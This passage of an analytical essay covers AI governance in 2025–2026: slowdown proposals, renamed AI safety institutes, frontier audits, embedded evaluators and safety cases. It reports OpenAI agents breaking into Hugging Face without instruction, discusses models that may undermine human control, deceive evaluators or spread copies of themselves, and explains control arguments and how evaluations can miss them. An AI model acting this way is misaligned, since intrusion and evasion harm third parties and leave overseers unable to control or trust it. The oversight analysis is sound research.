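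Five state legislators, including Wiener, soon asked for more. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing that outsiders could verify. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress in capability. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, but nobody has a scale for comparing the two kinds of progress.

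Nine days after the employees' statement, Amodei went further. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he had still thought in January that transparency laws were the right place to start. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

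President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement.

### What each side offered as proof

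According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing the pace was that AI had begun to help build its successors. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its software. That is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers work differently now, but writing more code does not necessarily mean faster scientific progress. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for the figure, and the company was preparing to sell shares.

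His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, which nearly everyone on his side cited. Bores and colleagues called recent incidents like it a "warning shot". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, whose company had caused the break-in, said on a podcast that the industry might need to slow down so that society could "harden around" the new capabilities.

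The break-in supports a slowdown only indirectly, because it has two possible explanations. If the agents' abilities had outgrown any precautions OpenAI could have taken, the company needed more time. If OpenAI had been careless, it needed better security and could have kept its pace. The difference matters a great deal to anyone choosing between a slowdown and stricter security rules, though Alberto, who mentions both possibilities, thinks it doesn't matter.

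Some of the evidence also changed as people repeated it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the incident as an unexpected result of a "joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", though Hugging Face was the victim. A reader would conclude that a partner's experiment had gone slightly wrong.

Amodei also warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful agents with the wrong goals could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. His opinion deserves some weight because he has seen more of these models than most people. But he gave no measurement of how much a slowdown would lower the probability,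 and the calculation depends on that number.

Trump doesn't give that number either. His answer is about the harm of losing a race and doesn't address how likely a disaster is. A company that opposes a general slowdown might argue instead that it can be trusted to delay its own models when it finds a problem. One such delay would show that the company can hold back a product, but not that every company will, or that the same company would do it again if a rival were about to release something better.

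## Public institutes drop the word "safety" (2025–2026)

Britain and the United States founded AI Safety Institutes in 2023 so that governments would not have to rely on companies' claims about their own models. Starting in February 2025, officials removed "safety" from the names of both institutes and then from the name of the international network they belonged to. If a label determines the work done under it, the work should have changed too.

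| Old name | New name | Date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | To reflect its focus on serious risks to security |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 | To test AI without holding back innovators |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | To help the science of evaluation keep pace with AI |
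| CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 | A presidential order replaced the term "AI" |

### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the first name change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

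Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. They were mostly right about its tests of models. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry, biology, hacking, AI agents and safeguards. But the institute's early description of its work also included discrimination and effects on democracy, so its remit did narrow.

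Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. The government had therefore kept bias on its agenda but moved it away from the specialists who tested the most capable models.

Kyle's party had been in office since July 2024, so a change of government in Britain cannot explain the new name. Ministers had told the UK Parliament that they would strengthen the "AI Safety Institute". The US government, however, had changed. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* notes that both countries had just declined to sign a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. US Vice-President JD Vance had argued there for prioritising growth over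 safety regulation. According to the published *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

British ministers may have wanted to please the new administration, but Kyle did not give that as a reason, and the government had promised economic growth, so it might have wanted a less gloomy word anyway. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Its mission, as stated on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

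### In Washington the instructions changed first

In March 2025, less than two months after President Trump took office, WIRED reported that NIST, which houses the American institute, had sent new instructions to its outside research partners. The old instructions had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted. The new ones left out all three and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". The institute kept "safety" in its name for almost three more months, so the renaming cannot have caused this change. The change of government is a much better explanation.

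In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He assigned the renamed centre mostly national security work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden back doors in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

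Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Others saw more continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, describes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the centre's title. Researchers can demonstrate that a model finds security flaws, but the people who first worried about AI safety feared a loss of control that nobody had yet observed. If officials apply the word strictly, the centre won't look for such a danger until someone has demonstrated it.

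The centre's published tests changed in purpose more than in method. In November 2024, the American and British institutes jointly reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and on its safeguards. In September 2025, the renamed American centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It again tested hacking skills and safeguards, but also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The American government was therefore still working on bias, but officials had removed fairness from their instructions to partners and begun measuring political bias in a rival country's products.

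Another project continued through two changes of name. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the partnership's first benchmark appeared in October 2026, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. This is evidence that work can continue under a new label, but it doesn't show the effect of a change of president, since Trump was already in office when the partnership began.

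### Money, staff and missing reports

The American centre's funding did not increase after it was renamed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports an allocation of $10 million a year, the same amount Congress provided in 2024 and about an eighth of what the British institute receives. Both bodies had dropped "safety" from their names, so the renaming cannot explain the difference.

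The American centre also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head then took over as acting director. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Supporters thought closer ties to the White House might bring the centre influence and perhaps funding, while critics feared political appointees would soften its findings to suit the industry.

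By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems. It continued to publish advice. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users ("SI" means "super intelligence"). Such a guide may improve other people's tests, but it provides no evidence about any particular model. The centre had published its DeepSeek report after losing "safety" from its name, so the renaming is a poor explanation for why the reports later stopped. Political control and the loss of staff are more likely causes, although neither is proven.

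### The network names its method

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco, its members said they aimed to "advance AI safety". A year later in San Diego, they adopted a name that refers to measurement and evaluation. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network still consisted of nine countries and the European Union, and Britain became its coordinator.

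The new name describes the network's work fairly well. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on a meeting in Seoul, held as the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results, draw out a model's best performance and keep records. The word "measurement" describes work the institutes can do even if they fail to achieve safety, but it doesn't specify which harms they should measure.

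Not all members followed the British and American example. Singapore and Canada still have AI safety institutes, and the French institute has "evaluation" and "security" in its title. All three wrote papers for the network on how to test AI. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can, holding back only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. By that standard, the American centre should at least have explained its missing reports to the public.

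### Accidents and attacks

Officials who replaced "safety" with "security" could draw on a defensible distinction between the two terms. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attacks on an AI system. A self-driving car that drives well unless somebody hacks it is safe but insecure, while a medical system is secure but unsafe if it keeps patients' records secret but treats some groups of patients worse than others.

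They explain the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice calculates a short number from the message, called a checksum, and sends both. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the checksum has 32 binary digits, a randomly garbled message will match it by chance about one time in 4.3 billion (2^32). But an eavesdropper called Eve can change the message, calculate the new checksum and send both, and Bob will notice nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

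The two problems also need different evidence. An engineer can estimate how often noise will defeat the checksum, because noise occurs at random. Eve chooses when to act, so her chance of success depends on her skill and knowledge. Testing a chatbot with random questions differs from red-teaming it in the same way.

Kyle, however, mostly used "security" to mean protecting people from criminals and enemies who use AI, whereas Lin and colleagues mean protecting an AI system from people who attack it. If a fraudster has to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards before it will write a convincing letter from a bank, Lin and colleagues would count that as a security failure. If the model has no safeguards, he can get the letter without attacking the model. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under "safety". Two evaluators could therefore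 run the same test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, and one could report the results under "safety" and the other under "security".

### An attack without an attacker

The distinction depends on intent, which makes it hard to apply to AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to. For OpenAI this was unintended behaviour, which Lin and colleagues would classify as a safety failure, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other intruder. Saying that the agents themselves intended the attack creates another problem, because the adversary is then also the AI system that security is supposed to protect.

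American agencies have since adapted existing guidance on cyber incidents to such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes their ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get around controls without instruction during training or evaluation. The agencies advise developers to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents, and to confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work.

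This is sensible, because a company needs to stop an intruder whether or not anyone sent it, but it helps less in preventing a repeat. After an ordinary break-in, a company can shut the criminals out and repair the flaw they used. Here the intruder is the developer's own product, and it may look for another way out unless somebody finds out why it left the first time. AI safety researchers have studied this kind of question since they first imagined cleaning robots that hide messes instead of cleaning them up.

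Kyle wrote to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this possibility. The British institute's remit is therefore wider than its name suggests. Yet Kyle excluded bias, even though hiring software that discriminates by mistake also does harm without an attacker. He chose the dangers he considered most serious, whether or not they involved an attacker.

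### Companies keep the word

While governments were dropping "safety", the companies whose models they tested went on using it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 25 from each. They searched each site for pages containing any of seven words, including "safety", "trust", "harm" and "accountability". Most of the documents were news updates or opinion pieces. Two of the researchers read sample documents separately and compared notes to develop a list of themes, which De then applied to all 75. The researchers also used critical discourse analysis to study how the companies' language supported their authority.

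They found that the companies assigned responsibility widely but left accountability vague. Responsibility meant duties to prevent harm. The companies took on some of these duties, but also asked governments to make rules and users to follow policies and avoid trusting the software too much. Accountability meant having to explain and justify harm that had already happened, and the documents seldom made clear who would face the consequences.

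The study is weaker evidence of how companies use the word "safety" itself. De and colleagues deliberately took a broad view of safety and collected pages that might not contain the word, so the broad range of subjects they found isn't surprising. They finished collecting in July 2025 and did not compare the companies' language before and after the institutes changed their names. Blog posts are also unlikely to show who pays for an injury, which usually depends on contracts, statutes and courts.

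The finding on accountability still matters because the companies were trying to influence those laws, and a company can promise safety in good faith yet prefer that others bear the cost when it is wrong. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make developers more liable, even though they may not have access to the developers' records. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

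### "Super Intelligence"

In the newest official label, "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence". On 25 September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Four days after the American announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies. For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" the way existing law defines artificial intelligence, so it gives no reason to think that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers more technology than an "AI Dialogue".

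It is also an unusually clear case of a label changing while its definition stays the same. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its old web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a planned guide to "Trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure. Other agencies mixed the terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

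The White House argued that the old name no longer fit modern systems. But researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so software that ranks job applicants now counts as "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the new term "just marketing", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*.

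The order could have more practical effects later. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which might replace the definition of AI in existing laws, though only Congress can make that change. A narrower definition might leave some software outside laws that now cover it.

The two meanings can already cause confusion. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which he meant future systems that people might be unable to control. An official who read his proposal using the order's definition would think he also wanted to ban software that ranks job applicants.

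## Audits of frontier developers and safety cases (2024–2026)

Someone had to decide whether a developer's test scores, red-team reports and written policies showed that its model was safe. Some researchers wanted outside auditors to examine the whole company and give an opinion. Others wanted the developer to write a safety case and let critics challenge it.

### Scope and independence

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen (2025) warns that vague terms let a company say it is red-teaming or auditing when its work would never reveal a serious risk. Her team sorted hundreds of assessments by scope, from open exploration to a single precise measurement, and by the assessors' independence, from the people who build a model to outsiders who have no contract with the developer and may be hostile to it.

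| Scope | Developer's own staff | Outsiders under contract | Outsiders with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exploration | Red-teaming before release | Red-teaming by experts the developer chose | Users hunting for faults in a public chatbot |
| A list of harms | The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed | Accounting firms' audits of large platforms in Europe | A campaign group checking a product against a list of human rights |
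| One harm | Anthropic's trial of help with weapon plans | Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models work against their developers | Journalists investigating one kind of injury |
| One measurement | A benchmark score | New York's yearly bias audit of hiring software | The error rates in *Gender Shades* |

Bogen placed only internal red-teaming and New York's audit on the chart, and she rates the audit as medium to high in independence. The other placements apply her definitions. Audits and evaluations each appear in several parts of the chart, so a reader can't tell from either word how broad or independent the work was.

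Assessors who gain independence usually lose access, so no position on the chart is best for every purpose. Scope involves a similar trade-off. New York's audit produces figures that people can compare between employers, but it is unlikely to reveal a new form of discrimination. Bogen advises legislators to choose the goal first and decide in advance what will follow from a bad result, because she has seen companies learn of a problem and continue as before.

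Her chart doesn't show how much the assessor was allowed to see. An outside contractor might get only a login for three weeks, or might have free access to the building for three years.

### What a frontier audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with that question. Miles Brundage had led the 2020 paper that recommended outside audits of AI developers' claims. In the fuller 2026 proposal, outside experts with access to confidential information would check what a company says and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harm that emerges from the way people use AI, such as addiction.

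The auditors would examine the company as a whole. Brundage and his colleagues use "abstraction error" for a sound finding about one part of a company that people mistake for a finding about all of it. They give several ways this can happen:

- The public chatbot is well controlled, but employees are using another model with wider permissions.
- The company gives a model a new tool, or loosens a filter, after the auditors have tested it.
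- Each component is safe alone, but together they let a model carry out a long series of harmful actions.
- The public service is hard to hack, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards.

To avoid such mistakes, auditors would look at computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company can't account for how it used its computing power, it may have trained a model that it did not disclose. Auditors may also learn from interviews that staff routinely skip parts of a policy that is excellent as written.

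### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors give either limited or reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", with cost estimates they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could attest | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The documents may not match what staff do |
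| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, safety cases, and staff from several departments | They repeated the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | The company may have hidden a system or falsified records |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including major decisions as managers make them | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
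| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Somebody may have invented a wholly new way of cheating |

A level describes how much confidence the auditors have in their finding. They could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

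Brundage and his colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 as an early goal for the leading ones. At level 1 the auditors largely rely on what the company tells them, and Brundage and his colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. They suggest that level 3 and 4 audits, which nobody could yet carry out in January 2026, might become possible during 2027 if someone funded the research. The best audit available in January 2026, which could catch carelessness, might therefore well miss deliberate deception by the company.

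The proposal also addresses the weaknesses that Enron exposed. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit, and a public body would inspect the auditors, as one has done in American accounting since 2002. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days.

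Nobody has tried the upper levels, so these are still designs. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits. That is a reason to treat the cost estimates with care, but it doesn't affect the argument about abstraction errors, which anyone can check against the examples.

### What laws and pledges mean by "audit"

Legislators and companies have used "audit" for several different arrangements. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and his colleagues recommend a similar interval for these, but want new releases and serious incidents to trigger separate reviews, and automatic monitoring for anything that changes daily. Leading companies release several models a year, so most of those models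 would reach the public between annual audits.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would propose its own plan for keeping risks acceptable. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate, and would have a legal defence against injury lawsuits for as long as they held one. This would give them a good reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, which only the attorney general could prevent.

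AB 1405, another California bill, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to join a public register through which people could report misconduct. The register could expose auditors who lie, but the bill set no standard for AI systems to meet, so even a competent and honest auditor would have to find a criterion elsewhere.

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves more to the companies. According to ITPro, OpenAI described what it had accepted as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The assessments therefore test whether a company's own controls work, and OpenAI chose its own assessors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that gets a bad report, or never commissions one, faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

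In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI also wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could supply the criterion that the accord lacks, if Congress wrote a criterion that a company could fail to meet.

### Evaluators inside the company

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports that Amodei wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic made this pledge, the most demanding of the pledges, in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

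Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best reason for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outside testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before release, and no test of that version could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, and evaluators can examine these only from inside the company.

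On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

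Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms on which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

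This right to report a refusal may prove the most useful term, because it gives OpenAI a reason to answer. But Apollo has to know what to ask, and other terms make that harder. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four appear to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

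The scope is also narrow. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although such checks were a main purpose of the original proposal.

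Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) puts the criticism most strongly, arguing that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators see. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. That criticism is fair if "independent" means free to look anywhere, but the assessors can still reach their own conclusions about what they see. Apollo's study lasts as long as a level 2 audit and includes some of the same access, but it covers only a few claims about models' behaviour, not the rest of the company.

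More access would not solve every problem. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Regulators and courts have powers that these assessors lack. A court, for example, can order a company to hand over documents that Apollo can only request. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, making the unproven allegation that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

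### Claim, argument, evidence and rebuttal

A safety case sets out its reasoning so that readers can judge it for themselves, whereas an auditor's opinion requires them to trust the auditor's judgement. Its top claim is that the system will not do certain things in a given setting for a given period. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Rebuttals are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the argument does not follow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the word "defensible" in its definition of a safety case, and an argument is defensible only if it can withstand challenge.

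Joshua Clymer and three colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). Their version requires the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below a threshold such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse catastrophes. The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the models, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Next it divides the system into parts and shows that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself. Finally, it considers what the parts might do together.

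The last step would have mattered in July 2026, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. A safety case that assessed each agent separately could have missed the danger this posed.

Clymer and his colleagues explain the main types of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is a baby. The model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody restricted it.
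- Control: the robber is in jail. The model might be able to cause the harm, but the developer's precautions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber doesn't steal. The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
- Deference: the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. An AI adviser with better judgement than people's vouches for the system.

Clymer and his colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments from inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, roughly in that order, as models become more powerful. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, it had to switch from an inability argument to a control argument for hacking. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave terribly when it meets a rare request, or may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Deference has the same problem, since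 the developer must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy. None of the 16 specific arguments that Clymer and his colleagues assess combines top ratings for being usable now, giving strong evidence and working for very powerful systems.

### A short safety case and a missing premise

Suppose a developer wants to release a model for six months. One outcome it must rule out is the model earning money, renting computers and spreading copies of itself across the internet. This example is invented, but the form of the argument and the test come from Clymer and colleagues.

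The claim is that the model will not spread in this way during the six months. The argument has six premises:

1. A red team has worked out that the model would need to earn money to pay for computers.
2. A model that can't open a worker's account on Mechanical Turk, the website for small paid jobs, can't earn the money.
3. This model can't open an account, even after training on recordings of people doing it.
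4. The training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not gain the ability during the six months.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking of strategies as a criminal, or the model itself, would be.

The developer has evidence for each premise. For the third, it let the model try 200 times, and the model failed every time. For the fourth, it trained another model in the same way, and that model learned to open accounts. For the fifth, it will repeat the tests every month.

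Then a critic points out that a user could open the account and give the model the password. The developer had assumed, without writing it down, that nobody would help the model. The second premise is therefore false, because a model that can't open an account may still be able to do the jobs. The 200 tests are still sound, but they no longer support the claim.

The developer could repair the safety case by testing whether the model can earn money with an account opened by someone else. If it can, the developer can no longer base the case on the model's inability and needs to show that its precautions would stop the model from spreading. More tests of the original kind would not help.

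The third premise is also too strong. By the 3/n rule, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, a model that tried 300 times would have about a 99% chance of opening at least one account:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^300 = 0.99

Small doubts about several premises add up as well. If the developer is 95% sure of each premise, and its doubts are unrelated, the probability that at least one of them is false is

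1 − 0.95^6 = 26%

If a premise is false, this argument can't rule out a catastrophe, though one might still not happen. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% in that event and zero otherwise, the overall risk would be 26% × 1%, or about 0.26%. That is more than twice the 0.1% threshold, even though the developer was fairly sure of every step.

The people who wrote the safety case are unlikely to notice the password, since they would have dealt with it if they had thought of it. Clymer and his colleagues therefore want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator can hear both sides, as in a trial. They cite the Nimrod review, whose author wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" for a similar reason. They go further by having different people write the two documents, and they suggest that regulators pay for the risk case so that it receives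 at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it seemed too late to argue for a model's safety only at release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

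Altman described the practice more confidently, saying that OpenAI "now" writes explicit safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's documents are safety cases in form but do not yet meet the standard of other industries. Someone who reads only Altman's version might expect a safety case that a British nuclear regulator would accept.

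Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers the model's training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of what it does. An employee from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors are to have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

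The dissenting report addresses the safety engineers' complaint that most safety cases lacked a skilled attacker. But the attacker works for the company, and some people with a veto are responsible for the research that a veto would delay. An outside risk case would be more independent, though the outsiders writing it would need enough access to understand the training run.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model by employees or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI later said a model must pass a safety review before it advances to each new stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but was not sure they would be enough.

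Outsiders can judge an argument only if they can read it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work is one published document that resembles a safety case. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not zero. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Readers can see which steps the two groups of experts disagreed about, which tells them more than a bare verdict of "safe" would.

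### Weak rules and weak premises

An auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its own rules even if those rules are too weak to prevent harm. For example, if a policy requires a committee to discuss each model before release, the auditor may find complete minutes of the meeting even though the committee ignored the danger. The statement in the level 2 example that a company followed its release procedure has the same weakness.

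Brundage and colleagues answer that their auditors would apply regulations and industry best practices as well as the company's own policy, and would choose their own measures. This is a good reply where such standards exist, and they accept that audits need meaningful standards to be useful. But industry best practices will include any blind spot that every company shares.

Companies have offered to help write the missing standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's argument that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, but they would be writing the standards they are judged by. Those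 standards would be more credible if a regulator could reject them.

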